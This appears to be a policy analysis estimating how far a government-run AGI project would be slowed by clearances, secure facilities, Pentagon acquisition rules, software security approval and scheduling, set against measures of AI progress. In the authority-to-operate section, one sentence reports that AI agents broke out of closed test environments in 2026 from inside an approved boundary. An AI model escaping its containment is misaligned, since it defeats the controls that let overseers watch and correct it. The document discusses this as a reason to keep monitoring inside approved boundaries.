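No company publishes the share of its researchers who are foreign citizens, but data on where researchers took their first degrees allows a rough estimate. The research group MacroPolo traced this for leading AI researchers, using authors at a major conference in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 37% had taken their first degree in the United States and 63% abroad, including 38% in China. Many of those who studied abroad have since become American citizens. If a quarter of them have, about 47% of all the researchers at American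 institutions are not citizens, and if half have, about 32% are not. The sample includes university researchers, and the estimate leaves out foreigners who came to America for their first degree, so 40% is only a reasonable guess for an AI company.

### A staff of 1,000

Suppose the government takes over a company with 1,000 researchers and classifies all their work as top secret. On the 40% estimate, 600 of them are citizens. Suppose also that 20 citizens already hold clearances, about 80% of the other citizens get interim access, and officials eventually refuse 30 people. The 80% figure comes from the council's estimate of how many people going through vetting can start work before a final decision. It is a generous assumption here because starting work is easier to approve than access to secrets.

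| When they can start on top-secret work | Researchers |
|---|---|
| Within days, with an existing clearance | 20 |
| After one or two months, with interim access | 460 |
| After about eight months, with a full clearance | 90 |
| Never, under the present rules | 430 (400 non-citizens and 30 citizens whom officials refuse) |

The project would have nearly half its researchers at work within two months, but never more than 57%. If only 30% were non-citizens, about 665 researchers could eventually work on it, and if half were non-citizens, about 475 could. Under these assumptions, the waiting time matters much less than the permanent loss of researchers. The project could also lose more than headcount if those excluded included the only people who understood some part of the training software.

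The president has several ways to reduce it. All 1,000 could work from the first day on anything the project left unclassified, much as the national laboratories employ foreign scientists on open research. Officials could also classify most of the code as secret and grant limited access widely, or the president could rewrite the citizenship rule. The Manhattan Project was more flexible about citizenship than today's rules are. The physicist Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, while Italy and the United States were at war.

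Politics may have the opposite effect. Officials showed with their June 2026 order on foreign nationals at Anthropic that they will accept losing foreign staff to protect a model.

### What a secure workplace requires

Staff normally work with compartmented information in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which can be one room or a whole building. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier that muffles sound and reveals any attempt to break through. Alarms and controlled locks protect the entrances, and builders treat ducts and cables as possible ways in. Some sites also need shielding, because computers give off faint radio signals that a spy can read from outside. Staff must leave their phones and smartwatches outside.

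A security official approves the design of a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) before construction and inspects the finished facility before anyone can use it. The government doesn't publish an average time for this, but a common rule of thumb for a new facility is a year or more from design to approval. Converting an existing office can take less time, and companies can rent space in a facility that already has approval. The project could build while its staff waited for clearances, so the two delays would overlap. A SCIF for a few hundred people would also cost little relative to the project's budget.

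Securing a data center is a much larger job, because it may hold a hundred thousand chips and needs technicians to replace the ones that fail. The government already has some classified computing to build on. Amazon has run a top-secret cloud region for intelligence agencies since 2014, and in November 2025 it announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in AI computing for the government, including classified regions. If the project instead took over an ordinary commercial site, it would have to add guards, barriers and new network equipment while the machines were running, and clear or replace the technicians.

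### What secrecy costs the people doing the work

At an AI company, a researcher who hits an unfamiliar error can search the web, download a fix from a public code library and ask a colleague in another city to check the result. On an isolated network, the researcher can't do any of this directly. Outside software and every later update must come through a checkpoint, where staff scan it and may need to approve it. Results must also be reviewed before they leave the building, and staff can't fix a failed training run from home.

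Losing AI assistants would slow the work most, since Claude models write most of Anthropic's new code. But the project could install a copy of its own best model inside the network, and the Pentagon's 2026 agreements with eight companies show that commercial models can run on classified systems. The project could also keep approved copies of public code libraries there. These measures would cost money and use some computing power, but they would prevent many of the everyday delays.

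Restrictions on who may talk to whom cause delays that are harder to fix with engineering. Szilard complained about these restrictions at the Manhattan Project. They can also slow modern AI training, because a change to the data can cause a fault that shows up in another team's work, and finding the cause takes longer if each team can see only its own part.

Nobody seems to have measured how much isolation slows AI research, so any estimate is a guess. For example, if checkpoints and reviews took an hour of each researcher's ten-hour day, the team would lose a tenth of its working time. The project would slow by less than a tenth if its experiments mostly waited for chips, and by more if the lost hour came while thousands of machines stood idle after a large training run failed.

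### What it would take to stop a foreign state

The usual reason for clearing staff and building secure workplaces is to protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without having to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, lists 38 ways to steal them, from bribing an employee to tampering with equipment before delivery. It also defines five security levels, each by the strongest attack it should usually stop.

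| RAND level | Attack it should stop | Approximate size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person for several days, with up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, with up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or a disloyal employee | Ten experts for several months, with up to $1 million |
| 4 | A routine operation by a leading spy agency | 100 people for a year, with up to $10 million |
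| 5 | A top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, with up to $1 billion |

A government that wanted to keep AGI from China would need RAND's security level 5, which RAND concluded nobody could reach yet. Some of the necessary tools did not exist, including hardware that would let people use a model without exposing its weights. RAND also recommended completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data can leave a site. Weights make a very large file, so a slow enough connection would make stealing them take months instead of minutes, which gives guards time to notice.

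In 2024, RAND estimated that reaching level 5 would take roughly five years or more. AI systems could not yet do much of the programming then, so the work may now go faster. Still, a project that began in 2027 and refused to train its best models until it reached level 5 might have to wait until the early 2030s, a longer delay than clearances and construction could cause together. A president in a race with China would more likely start with weaker protection and improve it along the way.

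RAND expected that level 5 would probably require help from the national security agencies. These agencies know which companies foreign spies are targeting and how, can investigate an employee's foreign ties, and employ people who break into well-defended networks. A company can hire good security engineers but can't buy most of these capabilities. Aschenbrenner went further, arguing that only a government project could protect AGI from a determined state. RAND's conclusion doesn't imply that the government must run the project, since the same agencies could help a private company.

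### What companies already do

A state project's security controls count as bureaucratic friction only to the extent that they exceed the companies' own, and that gap has narrowed. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard with more than 100 controls. Two people have to approve access to model weights, staff computers run only approved software, and the company limits the rate at which data can leave its systems. Anthropic designed the standard mainly to protect against criminals and ordinary insiders, and did not claim that it would stop the most capable states.

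The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had put fingerprint scanners on some rooms, kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked outside connections unless staff approved them. The company also limited which employees could discuss certain projects. Google DeepMind has tied the security targets in its safety framework to RAND's levels. Engineers at these companies already work with some of the inconveniences of a classified site.

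A state project would add government clearances, sealed buildings and a much stricter separation from the internet, and it would exclude most foreigners. Mishandling classified information is also a crime in itself, whereas an employee who leaks a company's secrets may face a lawsuit or a charge of theft. Companies might adopt more of these controls anyway as their models became more dangerous, which would cause some of the delay that people expect from a government project.

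### Whether the protection is worth the delay

Secrecy slows the project, but it may also slow rivals who would otherwise have copied its work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, expects a single project to be more bureaucratic. It also expects one to be harder to steal from, because there would be fewer security systems to attack and more money to defend them. But a single project would be a more tempting target, and China might attack it sooner and with more effort. Forethought could not tell whether the better security would outweigh the greater threat.

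The number of staff also affects security. Three companies with 100 researchers each have 300 people a spy could recruit. If the government merged them and expanded the staff to 1,000 to beat China, it would have one network to defend instead of three, but more than three times as many people to watch. An early theft might do less harm than Forethought fears, because the thief would get a weaker model that newer ones would soon overtake.

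Clearances reduce the danger from insiders without removing it. In 1944 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist cleared by the British, and Theodore Hall, an American cleared by the Army, both worked at Los Alamos and gave bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. The citizenship rule would have stopped some other cases. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked at Google, with copying more than 500 confidential files about its AI computers. But the rule would also exclude several hundred honest researchers from the staff of 1,000, and some of them might take what they knew to a rival.

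The trade-off looks better for model weights than for research ideas. Most researchers never need to copy the weights. They can run experiments through a controlled connection, so restricting access slows them only a little and keeps a thief from getting the whole result of an expensive training run. A research idea may be short enough to pass on in conversation, so protecting it means controlling what people say to each other, and this is where secrecy hinders research most. The government could therefore put the weights under the strictest protection and leave much of the research on the terms the companies already use. It would keep most of its foreign researchers and much of its speed, but some ideas would reach competitors.

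## Building and approving the software: what the defense record shows

Cleared staff in a secure building would still have to write the project's software, and officials would have to approve it before it ran on a government network. People who expect this to go badly usually cite the Pentagon's weapons programs. In July 2026 GAO published its annual assessment of 104 of the most expensive ones, on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion. The 75 that follow the ordinary process for major weapons take, on average, just over 12 years from the program's start to deliver a version that some military units can use and maintain.

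The true average time to delivery is probably longer than GAO's figure. GAO left out six programs that have no current delivery date, and several others have postponed important tests without moving their final deadline. The headline of Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) presents the average as a delay, but it is the total time to delivery, including the years officials planned for.

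The Pentagon also has a fast track, which is supposed to produce a working prototype or a usable weapon within five years. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 relied on technology that nobody had yet shown working in a prototype under realistic conditions. Some were barely past a proof of concept. Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on weapons buying, told Defense News that programs were using the fast track to develop technology instead of delivering it, and that "this is why we are not seeing capabilities fielded any faster". The F-15EX fighter, which entered with proven technology, reached full production within five years.

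This finding matters for AGI because nobody has built it yet, and a fast track can shorten reviews and paperwork but not the research. If officials put an AGI project on a five-year schedule and the research took eight, the project would appear in GAO's tables as another late program, even if bureaucracy had caused none of the delay.

### Why fixed requirements cause delay

In the Pentagon's traditional process, officials first list everything a system must do. Other offices approve the list, and the program sets a cost and schedule based on it. A contractor then builds the system over several years, and users test it near the end. GAO calls this linear development because each stage starts only after the previous one is finished.

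The process causes delay even if everyone works hard. Nobody can use the system until the slowest item on the list is ready. Users find serious faults late, when fixing one part means rebuilding others. Technology improves while the contractor is still working towards a list that officials wrote years ago. Officials can change the list, but only by reopening the contract, the budget and the approvals.

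For example, the Air Force planned 25 functions for the B-52 bomber's new radar before development began. After costs rose, the program dropped five of them. The radar can already perform those five, but connecting them to the aircraft would have cost too much. Production was due to start almost 31 months late. If the Air Force had begun with the few functions that crews needed most, it could have put those into service and decided on the rest later.

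Leading companies build the smallest version of a product that customers would find useful, give it to them, and use what they learn to plan the next version. They postpone any feature that is holding up the product. Pentagon officials, according to GAO, often measure success by how much they have spent instead of by what they have delivered.

AI companies also run many small experiments before each expensive training run. A researcher may try a new mixture of training data on a small model, see no improvement and drop the idea within days. If a project had promised Congress a particular method and a list of abilities for 2031, its managers would have to keep paying for that method or ask permission to abandon it. Japan's Fifth Generation project had this problem with its ten-year plan.

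The Pentagon has known about this for years and has partly changed its practices. In GAO's 2026 assessment, 51 programs reported using modern software methods, which rely on short cycles and frequent testing, down from 55 the year before. More of them now collect feedback from users. But fewer than half of these programs had a software factory, a shared set of tools that lets programmers, users and managers work together every day. Only three used the Pentagon's purchasing process designed for software. Most of the other 48 had to fit short cycles into a process whose requirements do not allow for them, so programmers could deliver software every few weeks and still be working from an outdated list of requirements.

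Security testing also comes late, when weaknesses are hardest to fix. The Pentagon's guidance recommended that fast-track programs finish certain cybersecurity tests before moving to their next stage, but only four of 19 had done so or planned to.

The Pentagon's business software, which includes systems for pay, supplies and accounts, may be a better comparison for AI than weapons are. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Fraud, Cyber, Performance Gaps Across $10.3B in DOD IT Programs* reports that 17 of the 18 large programs GAO reviewed in September 2026 were already in use. Ten said they developed software in short cycles, but eight of those ten did not show that they were using the required measures of progress and customer satisfaction. A year earlier, GAO had found that eight of 11 programs did use them. GAO may have asked for more evidence the second time, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.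 These programs do deliver working software, but managers often can't tell how well the work is going.

### OCX, the F-35 and the IVAS headset

Three of the Pentagon's best-known software troubles show how differently such programs can go wrong.

| Program | Original plan | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCX, a control system for GPS satellites | Ready in 2016 | Canceled in April 2026 | More than $6 billion, against a plan of about $3.7 billion |
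| Block 4, an upgrade for the F-35 fighter | 66 improvements by 2026 | A reduced set of improvements by 2031 at the earliest | At least $6 billion more than the original estimate of about $10.6 billion |
| IVAS, a headset for soldiers | First units in use in 2021 | Ended in December 2025 with nearly 10,000 headsets in storage | A production agreement worth up to $21.9 billion, most of it never spent |

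GPS satellites need constant instructions from the ground. In 2010, Raytheon won the contract for OCX, which was meant to send those instructions more securely and make use of the newest satellites' features. OCX is the closest of the three to a pure software project, with software making up about 41% of its cost, compared with 6% for the B-52 radar.

Managers had several warnings. In 2019, GAO found that the program was not acting on users' comments, so the number of unresolved complaints was growing. Program officials later blamed technical difficulty, poor engineering processes and the contractor's performance. They used some short development cycles but could not fully work that way because the requirements were fixed. By then, they thought identifying a smaller first version would be a step backwards.

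The Space Force accepted the GPS ground control system from Raytheon in July 2025, after granting several waivers, and began testing it with real satellites and equipment. Inside GNSS's *Space Force Terminates GPS Next Generation Ground Control Program After $6.27 Billion* describes failures throughout the system that the government and Raytheon couldn't fix soon enough to be useful. The Pentagon canceled the program on 17 April 2026. The $6.27 billion figure comes from the U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control System*, while GAO puts spending at more than $7 billion.

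GPS kept working because the Space Force had spent ten years improving its old control system while it waited for the replacement, OCX. TechRadar's *We need to deliver warfighting capability at a faster rate* reports that those upgrades gave officials the confidence to keep extending the old system instead. The Space Force had tried to do much the same job in two ways under the same laws. The small upgrades succeeded, although they were easier because they started with a system that already worked.

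The F-35 program shows that short release cycles don't help much when the software depends on a computer that isn't ready. Around 2018, the program planned to release new Block 4 software every six months. But many of the improvements needed a more powerful onboard computer, and that computer and its software were late. From July 2023, the Pentagon refused to accept new jets with the new computer. Deliveries resumed a year later with software good enough for training but not for combat. GAO reported in September 2025 that Lockheed Martin had delivered all 110 of its 2024 aircraft late, by an average of 238 days.

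An AGI project could have the same trouble if researchers had to wait for chips or a data center. But most AI experiments don't need the tests that F-35 software does, because engineers can restart a failed training run, whereas a software fault on a fighter can kill the pilot.

The problems with IVAS are harder to blame on traditional purchasing, because the program had many of the freedoms that reformers want. In 2018 the Army used an other transaction to hire Microsoft, which adapted its commercial HoloLens headset to show soldiers maps, targets and night-vision images. The Army also used the fast track and asked soldiers to try the prototypes.

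Soldiers found the headsets uncomfortable and no better than their existing equipment, and some testers reported headaches and nausea. The Army still ordered nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions, which it will not issue. A third version didn't fix enough of the problems, such as the weight on the helmet and poor performance in low light. In April 2025, the Army approved transferring the contract from Microsoft to Anduril, a younger defense company, and has since moved the work into a new program. GAO found that after seven years the program had produced nothing for soldiers to use.

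Flexible contracting helped the Army start quickly, but it also let the Army buy thousands of headsets before the design worked. GAO criticizes the Army for not acting on soldiers' feedback and for limited testing before production. An AGI project could make the same mistake by committing a huge computing budget to a training method that small experiments had not supported. This would be bad management more than bureaucratic friction, and waiving the contracting rules would not prevent it.

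### Project Maven, Kessel Run and GenAI.mil

The Pentagon has also delivered useful software within months. In April 2017 it set up Project Maven because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. By December, about eight months later, military teams in the Middle East were using Maven's first algorithms to pick out people, vehicles and buildings.

Companies had already developed the computer vision methods Maven used, and Google and others adapted them to military footage. Maven's team mainly collected and labeled images, connected the software to existing equipment and kept improving it once analysts began using it. Maven continued with other suppliers after Google left in 2019.

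Maven's first version reached a few analysts in eight months, but wide use took about eight years, partly because the product changed so much. It grew into a system, built largely by Palantir, that combines images and reports from many sources on one screen. The Army signed a $480 million contract for it in May 2024, and a year later the Pentagon raised the contract's ceiling to almost $1.3 billion. By then the system had more than 20,000 users.

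Kessel Run began with a problem at an American air operations center in Qatar, where in 2016 the staff planned aerial refueling on a whiteboard. The Pentagon was already paying Northrop Grumman to modernize the software at such centers, but that program was years late and its expected cost had doubled to about $745 million. The Air Force canceled it in 2017.

A small team of Air Force programmers and engineers from the software company Pivotal built a refueling planner in about four months, for roughly $2 million. The Air Force estimated that better plans soon saved more than that in fuel. The team wrote the planner but ran it on Pivotal's commercial platform, so it didn't have to build the underlying tools. The Air Force then expanded the effort into a permanent software organization called Kessel Run.

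Comparing Kessel Run with the Northrop Grumman program makes Kessel Run look somewhat faster than it was, because its planner did one job, while the canceled program was supposed to modernize a whole command center. When Kessel Run took on more of that larger task, the work took years, and centers kept using parts of the old system. But air crews had a useful planner in the meantime, which they would not have had under the original plan.

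GenAI.mil went from launch to mass use faster than either. In December 2025, five months after signing an agreement with Google, the Pentagon opened the website to give its roughly three million staff access to commercial AI models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Within about two months, more than a million people had used it. The Pentagon then added OpenAI's ChatGPT.

Companies had already built almost everything valuable in GenAI.mil, after spending years and billions of dollars on the models. The government supplied the website, user accounts, security approval and a large audience. The number of users measures only how many people tried it, and the Pentagon has not published good evidence of how much time the tool saves. It may be slow to find this out, because GAO found that the Pentagon, like three other agencies it reviewed, wasn't yet systematically collecting lessons from its AI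 purchases.

Unlike OCX, these successful projects had senior officials who protected the teams from ordinary procedures, and each team began with something small that users wanted. Like the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed, they are also famous because they worked. Still, Maven and Kessel Run show that software can be developed quickly under federal rules.

In all these cases, companies had already built the difficult part, which is the most important similarity for an AGI project. If the government took over the leading AI companies, it would have to produce the models it now buys for GenAI.mil. Its record as a customer gives little reason to think it could build them as fast. A project that kept the companies' research teams intact would preserve more of the advantage of relying on companies than one that replaced those teams with a new agency.

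### Authority to operate

Before a federal computer system can go into use, a senior official must sign an authority to operate, accepting the risk that someone will break into the system or that it will fail. Federal law makes agencies responsible for securing their systems, including those that contractors run for them, so a private data center working for the project might need this approval too.

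The process starts with an estimate of the harm a breach could cause. A public website needs fewer protections than a system that stores war plans. The team chooses security controls from a government catalog of more than a thousand, including rules for passwords, backups and physical access. It puts them in place and writes down how each one works. Assessors then test the controls and list the weaknesses, and the responsible official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An approval often lasts three years, though a large change to the system can require a new review sooner.

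Much of the delay comes from waiting and repetition. Software may have to wait while its assessor tests several other systems. The official who approves it has reason to ask for more evidence, because he or she could be blamed for a breach but would get little credit for an early launch. After one military service approves a product, another may insist on assessing it again. Pentagon policy encourages offices to accept each other's approvals, but a cautious official may still not trust a colleague's judgment.

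The Pentagon doesn't appear to publish an average approval time. People who work on such systems commonly estimate six to 18 months, but those estimates mix simple applications with complicated ones, and some come from companies that sell help with the paperwork. Measurements elsewhere in government are better. In 2018, the civilian software team 18F reported that it had cut its approval process from about six months to 30 days. It did this largely by having a small group of assessors and engineers work on one system at a time instead of passing documents back and forth.

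The General Services Administration reported a larger improvement in 2025 in its program that checks commercial cloud services so that each agency doesn't have to repeat the work. Approval had taken more than a year, and the GSA said it now took about five weeks. That figure covers the government's final review, not the months a company may spend preparing, but it shows that much of the earlier delay was avoidable.

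In 2018 Kessel Run received what the Pentagon calls a continuous authority to operate. Officials approved the team's development process and automatic security checks, so the team could release new software without seeking approval each time. The Pentagon issued guidance in 2022 to help other teams do the same. To qualify, a team must monitor its systems constantly and show that it can respond to an attack, which takes skilled staff.

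In spring 2025, the Pentagon announced the Software Fast Track, a plan to approve software faster by using automated checks and better information from suppliers. That September, it announced a new approach to cybersecurity risk, meant to replace occasional document reviews with constant monitoring. Its technology officials had criticized the old approach as slow and too dependent on checklists. No public figures yet show how much time either change has saved across the department.

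Individual programs sometimes get security approval ahead of schedule. The Space Force's new missile-warning satellite got its authority to operate in October 2025, according to GAO, before the end-of-year date the program had expected. Software for the satellite's main sensor was a bigger problem than security approval. It was late at the time, and the supplier's staff were working around the clock to test it.

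How long security approval delayed an AGI project would depend on when the paperwork began. Suppose approval takes nine months. If the project spent two years building a data center, its security staff could do most of the approval work during construction, so approval might not delay the researchers at all. The government could get computers fastest by taking over a company's running data center, but if it stopped work there until officials had approved the site, the researchers would lose the full nine months.

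Officials could keep the machines running by giving a temporary approval with conditions, such as moving some data or fixing particular weaknesses by a deadline. A president who cared enough to take over an AI company would probably insist on this. Slow approval of every later change is the greater danger. Researchers may alter their training code many times a day, so reviewing each change would be intolerable even if a review took only a day. The project would need something like Kessel Run's continuous approval, with strict checks on what enters and leaves the system and much more freedom inside it.

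Such freedom has a limit, because officials who relied only on controls at an approved boundary could miss the kind of failure they most need to catch. AI systems now write and run much of the companies' code, and the agents that broke out of their closed test environments in 2026 did so from inside an approved boundary.

### Software reforms since 2019

Most of the remedies are not new. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside technology advisers, published *Software Is Never Done*, a study for Congress. The board objected to the traditional process, in which officials declare a system finished and then begin planning its replacement. It argued that the Pentagon should instead release software early, keep improving it, and treat speed as the most important measure of a software program. It also recommended a separate purchasing process for software, simpler budgets and automatic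 security checks.

Congress acted on the main recommendation within months, and the Pentagon issued the final policy for its software acquisition pathway in October 2020. A program on this pathway can skip much of the ordinary approval process for requirements. It agrees with users on their broad needs and should deliver usable software within a year of first spending money on development, then release improvements at least once a year.

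Few large weapons programs have adopted the pathway. None of those in GAO's 2025 assessment reported using it, and only three did in 2026, although dozens of smaller programs use it. Two of those three switched to it after their five years on the fast track ran out. In March 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered programs to treat the pathway as the preferred option for all software development, and Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon is also favoring the purchase of existing technology, particularly software, over custom-built products. A large program with a signed contract can't easily switch to the pathway, so GAO's count may rise as new programs start.

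In November 2025 the Pentagon extended this approach to weapons in general. It wants to buy more commercial products and give more freedom to the officials who manage groups of related weapons. It also wants engineers on every program to be able to work in short cycles, and testers to fit their plans to a program's size and type. It will replace the long studies in which officials compare possible solutions before choosing one.

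On 3 December 2026, GAO reported on how the Army, Navy, Air Force and other services plan to carry this out, comparing their draft policies with the practices of leading companies. The plans let users and other interested groups advise the officials who manage each group of weapons, but they don't fully adopt development in short cycles or give those managers enough power to make trade-offs. A manager who concludes that soldiers need a simple radio next year more than an excellent one in six years might still be unable to change the requirement or move the money.

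Some of the services were reluctant to give managers that power. GAO also found that separate offices have always handled requirements, budgets and purchasing, and that combining these functions is difficult. The leader of an AGI project would need to change research goals, spending and suppliers together, as Groves could during the Manhattan Project. If that leader had to persuade three offices first, a change of direction that takes a company a week could take months.

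More central control can also create work. Defense One describes a proposal for the Pentagon's research and engineering office to review the military services' technology budgets. The services rejected it because they expected delays and less autonomy. GAO, however, thinks the office has too little influence to ensure that separate purchases fit together. Both objections are reasonable, and an AGI project spread across several agencies would have to choose between risking delays and less autonomy under central review and risking purchases that don't fit together.

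The Pentagon has also saved time by testing less. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the office that oversees realistic weapons tests by about half. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), which reports on another GAO review, describes weapons reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in how well they work and survive an attack. A program that skips tests can look faster judging by its delivery dates but leave its users to discover the faults later, as the IVAS testers did.

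GAO recently found that earlier reforms with similar aims had left slow, linear development in place, which is a fair reason to doubt that the 2025 overhaul will quickly change the department. But the reforms could help one AGI project without changing the whole department. The project could use the software pathway from its first day, hire managers who had worked that way before and ask the president to settle disputes. Kessel Run was already working in short cycles before the pathway existed.

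### How far the defense record applies to AGI

The 12-year average mostly covers ships, aircraft, missiles and satellites, which need factories, physical tests and trained crews, so it isn't an estimate of how long a government would take to train an AI model. GAO also doesn't count a weapon as delivered until the program has given it to people who can operate and maintain it. An AI model doesn't need a shipyard, and its developers can test it minutes after they finish training it.

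The people who build the training software also use it. If a tool is slow or confusing, a researcher can complain to the colleague who wrote it and get a better version that afternoon. The developers of OCX and IVAS, by contrast, had to learn what other people needed, and they learned it too late. Having the same people build and use the software is a strong reason to expect model training to have fewer of the Pentagon's usual software problems, as long as researchers stay in charge of their tools.

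The Energy Department's national laboratories are a better guide to research software than weapons programs. Between 2016 and 2023, they worked with universities and companies on the Exascale Computing Project, which spent about $1.8 billion preparing scientific software for a new generation of supercomputers. The project produced faster simulations in fields such as weather, materials and nuclear energy, and a large set of shared programming tools. It had formal milestones and federal reviews, yet the programmers released improvements throughout. Most of them worked at contractor-operated laboratories, which suggests using such laboratories rather than creating a new agency.

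The comparison is also imperfect because scientists on the Exascale project knew which equations they wanted to solve, whereas researchers trying to build AGI don't know which methods will work. The Exascale scientists weren't competing with companies that had much larger budgets, either. But the project shows that a federal program can manage hundreds of programmers and complicated software and still deliver something in less than 12 years.

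The weapons record applies most directly when the military puts a finished model into its own systems. An AI that helps plan air strikes has to connect to old databases, run on approved networks, and work for people who may have little time or internet access. Several offices would have a say in the requirements, and testers would want to know how often it makes dangerous mistakes. With GenAI.mil, the Pentagon made a general-purpose chatbot widely available within months, but Maven's slow growth is a better guide to how long it takes to change how commanders and analysts work.

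But some of this delay would happen even without government control. A private company that built AGI and sold it to the Pentagon would need the same security approvals and have to connect its model to the same old databases. A state project might finish these steps sooner, because its staff would already have clearances and its computers would already have government approval. But only the state project would also be delayed in research, because its programmers would need approvals for development systems that a private company can set up and change on its own authority.

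The Pentagon's trouble with deployment would hardly delay a project whose goal is a laboratory model that meets the strict definition of AGI. It matters more if the goal is a military advantage, because commanders must be able to use the model, and the time officials spend connecting it to their systems could offset a year saved in training. Private AI companies can use a new model in their own research the day it is ready, but a government project would need permission in advance to do the same.

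## Adding up the delay

The project's total delay is shorter than the sum of the waiting times at each stage because many stages can overlap. The table shows how long each stage ordinarily takes for a new agency that takes no shortcuts and builds its own data center.

| Stage | Ordinary length | Section with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Getting money from Congress | 19 months | Funding the project and buying computing power |
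| Tender to award | 10 or 11 months | Funding the project and buying computing power |
| Bid protest | 3 months | Funding the project and buying computing power |
| Hiring | 3 months | Hiring researchers under federal pay limits and keeping them |
| Full top-secret clearances | 8 months | Clearing staff and building secure workplaces |
| Secure offices | 12 months or more | Clearing staff and building secure workplaces |
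| Authority to operate | 9 months (an illustration) | Building and approving the software: what the defense record shows |

Done one after another, these stages would take more than five years, but adding up their durations overstates the delay if some can overlap. Schedulers instead look for the critical path, which GAO's *Ten Best Practices* defines as the longest path through a project's sequence of tasks. This path determines the earliest date the project can finish. Any task not on it has some float, which is the amount of time it can slip without delaying the end.

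For this agency, the critical path to construction consists of getting the money, awarding the contract and resolving the protest, which together take 32 or 33 months. Recruiting could begin when the money arrived in month 19, so the staff would have their clearances by about month 30. Cutting clearances from eight months to two would therefore not open the data center any sooner. The secure offices could be ready in month 31, and officials could work on the security approval during construction. Because these steps overlap, the wait before construction is about half of what the simple sum suggests.

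If the government instead took over data centers that were already running, it would not have to wait for a purchase. Clearances could then become the critical path, and the same cut might save the project six months.

Overlapping tasks can still cause more delay than the longest of them normally would. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a building that can't open until it passes two tests, each with a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and a third test with the same odds lowers it to 22%. An AGI project would need computers, cleared staff and an approved network before it could start. Multiplying the chances works only if the delays are independent, but a late budget could hold up all three at once. With the same odds for each, the chance that everything was ready on time would then be higher than 22%, but if one part was late,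 the others probably would be too.

### A formula for the total delay

Some friction continues after the project has started. Staff may lose an hour a day to security checks for as long as the project lasts, so the calculation needs to separate the start-up delay, which the project suffers once, from a lasting loss of pace:

D = S + W/r − W

D is the total delay and S is the start-up delay, both in months. W is the number of months private companies would have needed to reach AGI, counted from the day the government stepped in. The relative pace, r, is the project's speed after start-up divided by the companies' speed. If r is 0.8, the project takes ten months to do what the companies would have done in eight.

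Only lost work counts towards S. If the companies keep training models while lawyers prepare a takeover, the preparation causes no delay. If their researchers work at half speed during a four-month move, S is two months.

The inputs in these three cases are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Case | S | r | Delay if W = 24 | Delay if W = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agency | 6 months | 0.8 | 12 months | 9 months |
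| Companies kept intact under contract | 2 months | 0.95 | 3.3 months | 2.6 months |
| Merger whose pooled computers outweigh the friction | 6 months | 1.1 | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |

If W is 24 months, the new agency takes six months to start and another 30 to do the work, so it finishes in month 36, a year later than the companies would have. Half of that delay comes from starting late and half from working more slowly.

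A new agency could start work in six months, which is fast, if Congress took one month to pass an emergency law, hiring took three and interim clearances took two. Meanwhile, the agency would have to order computing under an existing contract, which typically takes about four months. If it followed the ordinary route and built its own data center, it would be at least 38 months late, not counting construction time.

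The formula also assumes that the new agency starts with everything the companies already know. An agency that started a year behind them would have 36 months of work to do instead of 24, and at the same pace it would finish 27 months late. This adds to the case for taking over or hiring existing teams.

A merger can make up for a slow start only if it then works faster than the companies would have. With S at 6 and W at 24, it has to do 24 months of work in 18 to break even, which requires an r of about 1.33. If AGI is 12 months away, it has to work twice as fast as the companies. That is why the merger's delay in the table grows when W is shorter, while the other two delays shrink. At an r of 1.1, the merger would need five and a half years to make up the six months it lost.

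### The pace of AI progress in 2026

How much a delay matters depends on how fast the companies would have been moving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, or a little over four months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the same update, puts recent growth at ten times a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. It expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

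If the time horizon doubles every four months, a 12-month delay amounts to three doublings. By the time the new agency's AI could handle tasks that take a person one day, the companies' AI would be handling tasks that take eight days. The delays of 3.3 and 3.8 months each amount to slightly less than one doubling.

These comparisons are rough because the measurements behind them are imprecise. METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If time horizons double every four months, going from 5 to 66 hours takes about 15 months, which is longer than the new agency's whole delay.

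The benchmark may also exaggerate how useful the models are in research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal figures from two companies to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for flawed tasks, and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If Naam is right, the project would lose less practical ability from a year's delay than three doublings suggest.

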